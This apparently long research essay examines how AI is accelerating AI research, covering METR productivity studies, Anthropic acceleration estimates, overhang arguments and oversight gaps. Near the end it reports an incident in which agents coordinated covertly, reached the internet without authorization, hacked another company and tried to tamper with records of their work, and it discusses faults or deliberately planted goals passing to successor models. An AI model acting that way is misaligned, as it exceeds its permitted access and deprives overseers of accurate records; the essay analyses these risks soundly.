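Randomly assigning when people may use AI is the cleanest way to measure how much it raises their productivity. In 2025, METR did this with experienced open-source developers, allowing them to use AI on only some of their tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower, according to Bowley (2026) in *METR's developer productivity research*.

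That result is now out of date because the developers used models from early 2025. They were also working on open-source software rather than AI research. Kwa attributes part of the gap between their perceived and actual speed to their inexperience with AI, but the gap is still a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

METR started a second trial but couldn't complete it, because many developers would no longer work without AI. Bowley points out that METR considered the data too compromised to support a reliable figure, though some readers took the partial results to show an 18% gain. The developers who refuse to give up AI are probably the ones it helps most, so a trial without them would tend to understate the average gain.

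Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's own judgment. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, between February and April and asked how much more value they created with AI. Kwa reports that the average answer was about twice as much. The gain in value can be very different from the gain in speed. If a researcher uses AI to make a chart in one hour instead of ten, the work goes ten times as fast. But if the researcher would have been willing to spend only two hours on the chart, that hour produced two hours' worth of value, which is a gain of two times.

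Anthropic's employees gave higher figures, with a median of four times in March 2026. In informal polls in October, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence because staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat channel. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

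### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, and the main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only uncertainty in each model's score. Members of the METR team did not all agree on the doubling, and the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two.

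METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.2 if progress is 1.3 times as fast and 2.6 if three times as fast.

Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip ideas that would take a day or two to code, and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

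The pace of AI progress can nearly double without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. AI was doing very little AI research then, but companies were starting to build reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and to rely more on reinforcement learning. METR may have good reasons to think the latest acceleration is different, but Anthropic redacted them.

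The figure also depends on which model marks the start of the acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses estimates that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the acceleration is dated from Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it is dated from Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Mythos Preview. The larger figure mostly reflects one unusually big improvement. Mowshowitz argues that a single jump followed by a return to the old pace could explain the public models' scores, but that the scores of later, unreleased models rule this out.

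METR also warns that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. Much research is messier. METR wrote in its report that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

### How much faster researchers must be

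AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. The table repeats the arithmetic from the start of this section, which gives labor and compute equal weight in software research and assumes that software accounts for half of progress.

| Source of the estimate | Researchers' speed or output | Software progress | All AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example with 80% AI-written code | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
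| Kwa's central estimate, mid-2026 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic survey, March 2026 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The last row is close to METR's estimate of the overall pace, which makes the polls more plausible than they sound. But two uncertain numbers can agree by chance, and the result depends on the weights. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt that gives labor a weight of 0.55 and doesn't account for hardware separately. Under that formula, a 2.8-fold gain for researchers speeds up research and development 1.77 times, and a 3.5-fold gain doubles the pace.

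Cotra works backward from METR's result to estimate how much faster researchers have become. If overall progress is twice as fast and hardware has not sped up, software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Squaring this gives a four- to ninefold speedup for researchers. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labor. A tenfold speedup means that each researcher does everything ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

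Earlier guesses about the productivity gain needed to double the pace of AI progress ranged from fivefold to around fortyfold. Anthropic gave the highest figure in April, when it said the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research was very skeptical of this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guessed that fivefold would be enough. It put the figure from the AI Futures Project's model at around eightfold. If Redwood Research was right, a true fourfold gain in March would already have nearly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic said at the time that the speedup was well short of a doubling, so either its employees were overestimating their gains or Redwood Research's guess was too low.

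### Training loss as a measure

Another measure of progress is how well models predict text. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Toner and colleagues report that some companies have begun to track how much compute they need to reach a fixed training loss. If that amount halves, their algorithms have become twice as efficient.

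The speed at which loss falls is harder to interpret. Scaling laws describe how loss depends on compute. In their simplest form,

loss = *E* + *A* / *C*^*a*

where *C* is effective compute, *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable, and *A* and *a* are constants. Suppose *a* is 0.05 and the removable part of the loss starts at 1. The first tenfold increase in effective compute lowers it by 0.11, the next by 0.10, and the one after that by 0.09.

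Even if effective compute grows at a steady rate, loss falls more and more slowly. If a company's loss began to fall much faster without a matching rise in training compute, the likely cause would be better algorithms or better data.

Better algorithms could come from AI-assisted research, but falling loss alone would not show whether AI helped find them. Human researchers might have discovered a network design whose loss falls more with each increase in compute, which would change *a* itself.

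The choice of test text could matter too. A model that trains on more code will predict code better without improving as much at other things. AI may also have written much of any recent code in the test, and such code is probably easier for a model to predict than code written by people. Loss on older, human-written text from several fields would help separate these explanations.

Even if AI were entirely responsible for a large fall in loss, that would not show how much faster research had become. Pretraining is only one part of building a model, and the same fall in loss does not always bring the same gain in useful abilities.

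### What to track

Better data may not settle the argument about where automation is heading. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop for researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or an early plateau, and that both sides could explain away contrary evidence. For example, models at the time had trouble using a mouse and keyboard, which people expecting a plateau could see as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people expecting rapid progress could see it as a problem with the software around the model that would soon be fixed.

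The workshop also discussed an "expanding pie", in which people keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires but AI can't yet do. Researchers could then still be needed in 2028 even if AI had automated nearly all of the research tasks of 2025. To detect this, companies would have to record their researchers' new tasks as well as how many of the old ones AI has taken over.

Toner and colleagues arrange benchmarks for AI research on a ladder with four rungs: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting a research strategy. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two. The time AI takes to climb from one rung to the next might help predict when it will reach the top, but data on the top rung may come only shortly before full automation.

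They suggest comparing how much of a company's compute goes to experiments designed by AI with how much goes to those designed by people. Company leaders would not give scarce chips to AI-designed experiments unless they trusted AI's research taste. Hiring is a slower signal. A company that stops recruiting junior engineers but still recruits senior scientists probably expects to automate engineering first.

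*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how spending is split between people and computing, and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. The measures are more useful together, because AI making more of the important decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work is more worrying than either trend alone. Data on researchers' time would also improve estimates like Kwa's. If Anthropic's staff still spend about half their time coding, the elasticity between coding and other work is close to 1, and if they spend much less, it is lower. The paper also recommends tracking whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research.

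Chan and colleagues found that, as of September 2026, reporting laws either did not adequately cover AI companies' internal use of AI for research or did not specify which indicators to report. They want companies to disclose how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, because economists need this to estimate whether progress would accelerate after full automation. Companies could give the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, or publish them only as industry averages.

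### What outsiders cannot see

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Outsiders usually learn of a model when it goes on sale, but a company's researchers may have been using it for months. One of the most useful facts METR obtained was the date each unreleased model became available to most Anthropic employees, because no one can place internal and public models on the same timeline without such dates.

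METR's staff saw internal scores and interviewed researchers, but they neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version, which Brinsa describes, put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said they might already have crossed its early warning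 threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months after the date of the models it covered.

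## Why might early automation make the transition safer?

The main argument that early automation could improve safety is that it makes the approach to very capable AI more gradual, even though it also brings that AI closer. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman wrote that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one and that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. He added that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination of timing and takeoff speed was an early AGI followed by a slow takeoff, because an early AGI would make coordination easier and leave less of a compute overhang. An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as idle chips or untried ideas, that developers could suddenly put to use.

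In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two outsiders, Hadshar and Lintz, reconstructed the argument for building AGI soon, though neither fully accepted it. They agreed that a slow takeoff would be safer if AGI came late, because people would have more time beforehand and just as much during the takeoff. But a slow takeoff may be less likely later, the argument goes, because there could be more companies to coordinate and more chips available to speed up AI progress.

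Early automation is one way of hurrying, and the argument for it has four premises:

1. A gradual takeoff is safer than a sudden one.
2. Using models for AI research early makes the takeoff more gradual.
3. Time close to the danger is worth more than time now.
4. Each generation of models can help make the next one safe.

### Learning from weaker systems

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump. If that were right, developers could only prepare by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it first withheld its 2019 model GPT-2.

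OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some employees use a new model, saw failures that its tests had missed, withdrew access, and restored it after adding new tests and safeguards. If OpenAI had gone straight to a much stronger model, it might have met the same failures when they were harder to contain.

Some safety methods also become possible only once the models they apply to exist. For example, developers can look for signs of bad intentions in the steps that a reasoning model writes down. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that advances in reasoning models made this method possible, but that the company can rely on it less and less, partly because newer models are much smarter even without writing their reasoning down. What people learn from one generation of models may therefore stop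 being true a few generations later, and OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive."

Small steps are safer than a leap only if people learn something between them. Suppose a company releases ten models in turn and each has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is about 18%, so the ten releases are no safer than a single leap with an 18% risk. If the company learns enough from each release to halve the risk of the next, the total is only about 4%.

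That kind of learning takes time, and even a smooth takeoff may not allow enough of it. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* points out that forecasters typically call progress continuous when it follows the trend of past data, and asks what OpenAI means by the word. Ten models released over ten weeks could fit such a trend and still leave almost no time to study any of them.

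A gradual takeoff also gives rivals time to catch up. The *Takeoff speeds report* predicts that a faster takeoff would leave fewer companies and countries in contention, so a slower one would require more of them to be careful. Hadshar and Lintz reply that this matters less if AGI comes soon. When they wrote in 2023, there were only a handful of leading companies, all Western, and most said they took the risks seriously.

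### Using up the overhang

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, used the overhang argument to explain why he refused to sign a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In a book passage quoted in the forum post *williamkiely's shortform*, he imagines a ten-year moratorium on AI during which chips and data centers keep improving. When it ends, a gifted programmer in a parent's garage starts again with a far better computer.

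A commenter on the post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* roughly calculates that if a pause lasts three years and chipmakers release three new generations, each four times as good as the last, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power at the end. But *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause would also reduce investment in chips, research and infrastructure, and that fewer people would enter the field, so there would be less to catch up with.

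History offers little support for sudden catch-up growth. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) looks through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event, such as a war or a ban, interrupted steady progress, which then quickly returned to the old trend because some essential input had kept improving in the meantime. It finds no good example. The closest is the land speed record, which hardly rose between 1939 and 1963, while engineers were developing jet engines for aircraft. Once a jet-powered car broke the record, speeds rose rapidly for two years but didn't quite get back to the earlier trend.

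AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and talented people move elsewhere while it lasts. A ban also reduces demand for the banned technology's essential input. Almost none of the world's jet engines go into racing cars, but AI is a major market for advanced chips, so a ban on AI progress would probably slow chip development too.

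These reasons apply to a general ban, but they are much weaker if AI companies merely decline to use their own models for research. Customers would still pay for AI and investors would still fund data centers, so chips would keep accumulating while research labor stayed scarce. If companies later decided to automate research, they would add a great deal of research labor when a large stock of chips was already available. The overhang argument for early automation is therefore stronger than the historical record suggests.

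In the earlier four-year example, early help brings full automation forward from four years to 2.25. The company then has 7.5 times fewer chips than it would have had at four years without early help, but its software is 7.5 times better, so it can run about as many AI researchers. However, these researchers have fewer chips for experiments, and earlier models have already made more of the easy improvements. With these differences and its middle values, Forethought's growth equation implies that software progress after full automation starts at about a third of the pace it would have had without early help.

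### Spending on chips

That result assumes that the number of chips grows at the same rate with or without early automation. If useful models attract more investment, the number will grow faster with early automation. Suppose the company has as many chips after 2.25 years as it would otherwise have had after four. It then reaches full automation sooner, but with the same number of chips and the same software as it would have had without early automation, so the takeoff is no more gradual.

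*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects the idea that developers should extract as many capabilities as possible from existing systems to avoid an overhang. It argues that the downsides are much greater than they appear. One plausible downside is growing investment, since impressive models attract money for larger ones.

Altman's own plans soon put the compute argument in doubt. In February 2024, *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* asked whether Altman had changed his mind about overhangs, since he now wanted to raise huge sums to make more chips. Its author noted in a later comment that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* gives a similar figure for the company's plans.

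This spending may create an overhang even if no chips sit idle, because a company can move busy chips from one use to another very quickly. That weakens one defense of the spending, which is that if every new chip goes straight into an AI data center, developers find out at each step what slightly larger models can do, and no unused stock builds up. In the week after OpenAI tightened security restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A company that had just automated its research could presumably move chips from serving customers to running AI researchers in much the same way, though one week at one company is thin evidence.

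### Whether companies can choose a slow takeoff

One reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* objected in a comment that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. The reader argued that companies can choose whether to go faster now, but that the result depends on which world they are in. In one imagined world, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so accelerating lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, overhangs matter a great deal and alignment is only tricky, so accelerating raises the chance from 5% to 50%.

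If the two worlds are equally likely, acceleration raises the average chance of survival from 3% to 25%. With these numbers, acceleration is the better choice as long as the second world has a probability above about 2%. But the numbers are invented, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If holding back gave a 20% chance of survival in the first world instead of 1%, acceleration would be better only if the second world had a probability above about 31%.

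Hastening AI does not always make takeoff slower. In the discussion of Altman's chip plans, one participant offered two thought experiments. If the next century's technical and economic progress all happened tonight, takeoff would last one day. If everyone on Earth slept for 20 years and then carried on, takeoff would come later but be no faster. Going faster now makes takeoff slower only if some bottleneck remains and holds back the last stage. In Altman's 2023 argument, that bottleneck was chips. Automating software research fits his argument better than building chip factories does, because it speeds up software while the chips still have to be manufactured.

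But early automation also speeds up the period it is supposed to lengthen. In the four-year example, the late period runs from one human-pace year before full automation to ten human-pace years after it. Without early automation, the year before takes 12 months and the ten years after take another 12, for a total of 24. With early automation, the year before takes only three months, so the late period is longer only if the next ten human-pace years take more than 21 months. That requires an average pace below about 5.7 times the human pace, instead of 10.

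Starting at a third of the original pace would be slow enough, but the pace would climb again as new chips arrived. The time early help can add is also limited. With the same supply of chips, a company that has had early help is always at least as far along as it would have been without it, so the late period can't end later and can only get longer by starting earlier. In the example it starts 12 months earlier, so it can grow by at most 12 months, and each month it grows leaves at least one month less for preparation beforehand.

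### What a later month is worth

Suppose the ten years of human-pace progress after full automation take 27 months. Early help then lengthens the late period by six months but shortens the time before it by 12. This is a good trade only if a month in the late period is worth more than two months before it.

Another comment on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* arrives at the same ratio by considering a pause. If better chips and better algorithms contribute equally to AI progress, and chips keep improving during a six-month pause, developers can quickly make up half of the missed progress once it ends. The pause gains six months now and costs three later. Let a present month be worth 1 and a later month *v*. The pause is worth having if

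6 > 3*v*

or in other words if *v* is less than 2. For a company deciding whether to speed up by the same amount, the test is reversed. It gives up six months now to have three more later, which is worthwhile only if *v* is greater than 2.

The break-even point depends on how much of the missed progress developers make up. In *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman considers two extremes, one where progress jumps back to where it would have been and one where it resumes at the old rate. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere between them but doesn't know where.

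| Missed progress made up after a six-month pause | Later months lost | The pause helps if a later month is worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | any amount |
| A quarter | 1.5 | less than 4 present months |
| Half | 3 | less than 2 present months |
| All | 6 | less than 1 present month |

Several people have guessed that a later month is worth far more than two present ones. Another comment on the reconstruction estimates that time during takeoff is worth ten times as much as time before it, at least for alignment research, because earlier researchers had made assumptions about AI that turned out to be wrong. Davidson, discussing when to pause, says that a pause could plausibly do ten times as much good if AI were already capable enough to help solve the problems at hand. If *v* is 10, a six-month pause that removes three later months does five times as much harm as good.

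*v* depends partly on how closely the models available at the time resemble the dangerous ones, and partly on how many people are working on safety. If research is twice as useful later because the models are more relevant, and three times as many people are doing it, *v* is 6. Regulation may also progress faster later, since governments often act only after they have seen a problem.

Other work, such as negotiating a treaty or finding ways to verify one, has to start early because it can take years, and a month spent on it now may be worth as much as a month later. If such work makes up half of what matters and *v* is 6 for the rest, the overall *v* is 3.5. Time near the danger is also worth little if companies spend it racing each other. In the same discussion, another participant warned Davidson that future models may speed up mathematics, coding and the manipulation of people much more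 than the fields in which people most need help.

If time is worth more later, it seems natural to save any pause for the end. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023) calls this a surgical pause and suggests pausing for the six months just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study.

In *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026), Katja Grace objects that nobody can stop at exactly the right moment, because a pause takes time to put in place and AI keeps improving in the meantime. By the time people are sure that models are dangerous, Grace argues, it is very late to begin. Grace also thinks that a first pause would make later ones much easier by showing that it can be done. One commenter was about evenly split on whether it would, since a pause that seemed to achieve little might discourage people from trying again. Another noted that a company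 or country pausing alone would fall behind if it stopped for longer than its lead over its rivals, which is a reason to save the pause for later.

The ratio also falls as the danger gets closer. In 2023, a later month might well have been worth ten present ones, because researchers were studying models quite unlike those they feared. The argument may have justified speeding up then. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect full automation in 2027, the danger is already close and *v* can't be far above 1. Giving up six months now for three next year would then make little sense, and the same argument would favor slowing down.

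### Help from each generation

Later months are most valuable if models can do much of the safety work. In Hadshar and Lintz's reconstruction, developers use each model to help align a slightly stronger one. This assumes that checking alignment research is much easier than doing it, and that a model can be useful for this work without being dangerous. A reader replied that people may have no good way to evaluate models smarter than themselves. This process also has to keep up with capabilities, and Pachocki warns that alignment progress may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence.

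### How OpenAI's position has changed

OpenAI's leaders still want to automate AI research, but they now give different reasons. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) expect automated AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. They argue that researchers will need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment. They also want an international organization that could make it possible to slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary.

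In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI, for example by securing critical computer systems while there is still time. Unlike the overhang argument, which concerns the shape of the takeoff, this argument is about what the models can do.

Pachocki also says that OpenAI focuses on automating research because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. That explains why one company would do it, but doesn't show that it makes the world safer. Pachocki adds that greatly accelerating the research may not be the right choice for the field as a whole.

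According to Pachocki, no AI company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and voluntary slowdowns should become common until developers share safety standards. On the same day, OpenAI stated that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue. It had recently stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after a security incident. But Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company published this call for caution alongside evidence of how much its agents were speeding up research.

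The two positions are more compatible than they look. Altman had already written in 2023 that AI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and that the final stages of the transition would probably be fast even if it started slowly. The argument about the value of time supports moving quickly at first and slowing down near the danger. But a company that gives up early months to have more time later gains nothing if it, or a rival, then goes through the later period at full speed.

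## Why might early automation make the transition more dangerous?

Early automation brings the most dangerous period closer and changes who understands and controls the research, though it also gives people better tools before that period begins. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample may lean toward people already interested in the subject, since 157 of the 182 invited researchers did not take part.

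Some of the dangers have already begun, including the loss of human understanding and secrecy about the strongest models. Others would come mostly after full automation, such as one company or country pulling far ahead of the rest.

### Work that AI does not speed up

Ord expects AI-driven research to speed up the processes that create risk more than the ones that reduce it, which include deliberation inside a company and society's efforts to understand and respond. Some of these processes are slow by design. Anthropic notes that more intelligence can't make an election happen before the date a constitution sets. It also can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

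In the four-year example, suppose a government starts work on a law at the end of the first year and needs two years to bring it into force. Without early automation, the law takes effect a year before full automation. With early automation, it takes effect nine months after full automation, when AI has made another 7.5 years of progress at the human pace.

The mismatch is worst where a threat can skip the slow steps that a defense requires, as with viruses and vaccines. In a made-up example, a new threat takes a year to design, and the defense takes a year to design and another year to manufacture and distribute. If AI makes all design ten times as fast, the defense arrives in about 13 months instead of 24, but a new threat can appear about every five weeks. About 11 threats can then appear in the time it takes to deploy one defense, up from two.

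The danger also depends on the order in which AI abilities arrive. Chan and colleagues give the example of models gaining advanced biological skills before there are adequate safeguards against their misuse. If AI instead learned to forecast attacks before it could do much to assist them, faster research could make people safer at every later stage, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. The same paper suggests that rapid progress might spur governments to act, but might also push them into hasty rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

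In largely digital fields, attack and defense could both move at the speed of AI. The record in cybersecurity is mixed so far. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic effort to secure important software, the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the hard part is now patching them fast enough. AI can also speed up repairs. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. But these fixes were to Anthropic's own systems. A flaw in widely used software stays open until thousands of organizations install the patch, and many are slow to do so.

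Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and cybersecurity, long before it does so in general, which would give society more time. They add that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval all take time. According to Toner and colleagues, if AI that can do AI research still needs a lot of data or trial and error to learn each new field, large effects elsewhere will lag behind the automation of AI companies, and governments could use that time to respond.

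I find this the most hopeful of the replies, but it has a weak point.

AI research is one of the fields in which companies are trying hardest to make AI superhuman. Even if AI became superhuman only at AI research, it would then become superhuman in all other fields sooner.

The shortage of time is already a mild problem. The AI Futures Project estimated in November that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. At that rate, if a law takes two years to pass, AI would advance in the meantime as much as it used to in about 3.4 years. At ten times the historical rate, it would advance as much as it used to in 20 years.

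### Losing sight of how models are built

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much people achieve. Automation can widen this gap by creating more work to check and leaving fewer people who know the systems well enough to check it. Toner and colleagues add that competition pushes companies to spend less time on review, and that AI-run research would probably produce fewer results that people can understand.

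Signs of this appeared in August 2025, when Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work to Claude, yet some already worried that their skills were fading. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision": using AI safely requires the same coding skills that heavy use of AI may erode. One security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way"; only someone with experience would have noticed the problem. Another employee pointed out that people who track down a hard bug by hand read a lot of irrelevant code and learn how the whole system works, which they don't do when Claude takes them straight to the bug.

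Junior staff may lose the most, because they have not yet built the knowledge senior engineers use to judge AI's work. ITPro reports on a randomized experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in which 51 people completed a task using a programming library that was new to them. The results suggest that frequent use of AI can hinder learning. But the sample is small, and failing to learn a new tool is different from forgetting a familiar one.

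Delegation has gone much further since then. By May 2026, one Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months. Another said that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Anthropic chose these remarks to illustrate its own article, so they don't show how common such experiences are.

Other employees in the 2025 study were unconcerned. One admitted to losing skills but thought they would come back if needed. Several compared the change to earlier ones in programming, when people stopped writing machine instructions directly and began writing in more readable languages that other software translated. Most programmers lost a detailed understanding of computer memory, but software did not get out of control as a result. The comparison is imperfect because translation software very rarely makes mistakes, while current AI systems sometimes misreport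 what they have done.

A stronger reply is that AI can do much of the checking. It can watch every action another AI takes, while human employees would not tolerate being watched that closely. When Anthropic reviewed past changes to its code, it found that an automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Its engineers had missed all of these bugs. But the automated review would have missed the other two-thirds, which were ordinary mistakes, and a fault that a model hid on purpose might be harder to find.

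This danger arises mostly before full automation, as people gradually hand over the work. They gain experience supervising automated researchers, but their other skills fade. If AI took over all the research at once in a sudden takeoff, a company would still employ people who knew every part of its models, but none of them would have that supervisory experience.

### Faults passed to successors

AI already helps shape later models. According to Toner and colleagues, companies use language models on a massive scale to filter training data, grade answers and carry out safety training. An employee of one leading company told their workshop about using internal AI tools to create around a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than one person could have made alone.

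If a model doing AI research has a fault, the next model may pick it up. For example, a model that grades its successor's answers might score confident ones above correct ones, and the successor would then learn to sound confident, even though nobody intended it. Anthropic worries that the rare misbehavior of today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control.

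The deliberate version is more alarming but requires more assumptions. Ord warns that one unaligned AI could corrupt every AI that came after it. To do so, it would need a lasting goal that its developers did not intend, a way to influence its successor's training, and enough skill to get the change past every check. The workshop participants thought that such a goal could arise by accident or that a malicious person could plant it.

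In the accidental version, whether a fault spreads depends on how much of it checks remove in each generation. As an invented example, suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of tasks, and the rate would triple with each new generation if nobody intervened. If checks remove half of the problem each time, the rate grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation and reaches nearly 6% after ten generations. If checks remove 80%, the rate shrinks by a factor of 0.6 per generation and practically disappears. The rate stays constant if checks remove two-thirds, so a small decline in the quality of checking can cause a fault to spread when it would otherwise have died out.

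An incident in 2026 showed that models can defeat some of the controls developers rely on. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own work. The agents did not corrupt a successor model, but people would need accurate records to notice if a model tried to do so.

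Good behavior might also be passed on. Anthropic suggests that well-aligned models could find safety methods that people have missed, or could be wise enough to stop if they found none. Automating early also means starting with weaker models, which are probably worse at hiding what they do, so developers have a better chance of catching the first attempts at misbehavior and learning from them. But AI will also have helped build several generations of models before research is fully automated, so a fault that developers miss early has longer to spread.

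### Bigger steps between models

Ord also argues that AI-driven research would make each release a larger jump in capability, leaving society no chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. This assumes that companies don't release models more often as progress speeds up. If the pace of progress and the frequency of releases both doubled, the jumps would stay the same size.

Claude Mythos Preview is an example of a big step. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that the model scored about 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

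Across the industry, however, releases have become much more frequent. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, found an average of 38 days between major releases in 2023, 14 in 2025 and 8 so far in 2026. If AI now improves twice as fast as in 2023, the average release brings about 16 days' worth of progress at the 2023 pace, down from 38. The average combines several companies' releases, so the steps between one company's releases could still be growing. Smaller steps also don't help much if nobody has time to study a model before the next one appears.

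The largest steps would probably come after full automation, when the pace is highest. Early automation could make the step at that point smaller. In the four-year example, it reduced the jump in pace from tenfold to 2.5-fold. Early automation is more likely to help with this danger than with any other, provided that companies let outsiders see the models in between.

### Models that outsiders cannot see

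Companies have always had their models before the public did. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. If automated research moved at ten times the human pace, the same delay would leave the public behind by almost six years of progress at the human pace.

A company whose model can do AI research has new reasons to keep it private. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such models for their own use. The most common reason was that a public model would help competitors. Another was that chips used to serve customers can't be used for research at the same time. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing could replace $1 million in researchers' salaries.

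Some pressures work against keeping the best models secret. Companies need revenue to satisfy investors, employees leak, and researchers like to boast about what they have built. But a company could keep its best model for itself and meet much of the demand with a smaller, cheaper model trained to imitate it.

Internal models may also be riskier to use than public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies often give their staff versions that comply with any request. These models may be able to read private code and start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Users and journalists can report a public model's misbehavior, but outsiders get no such signals about an internal model.

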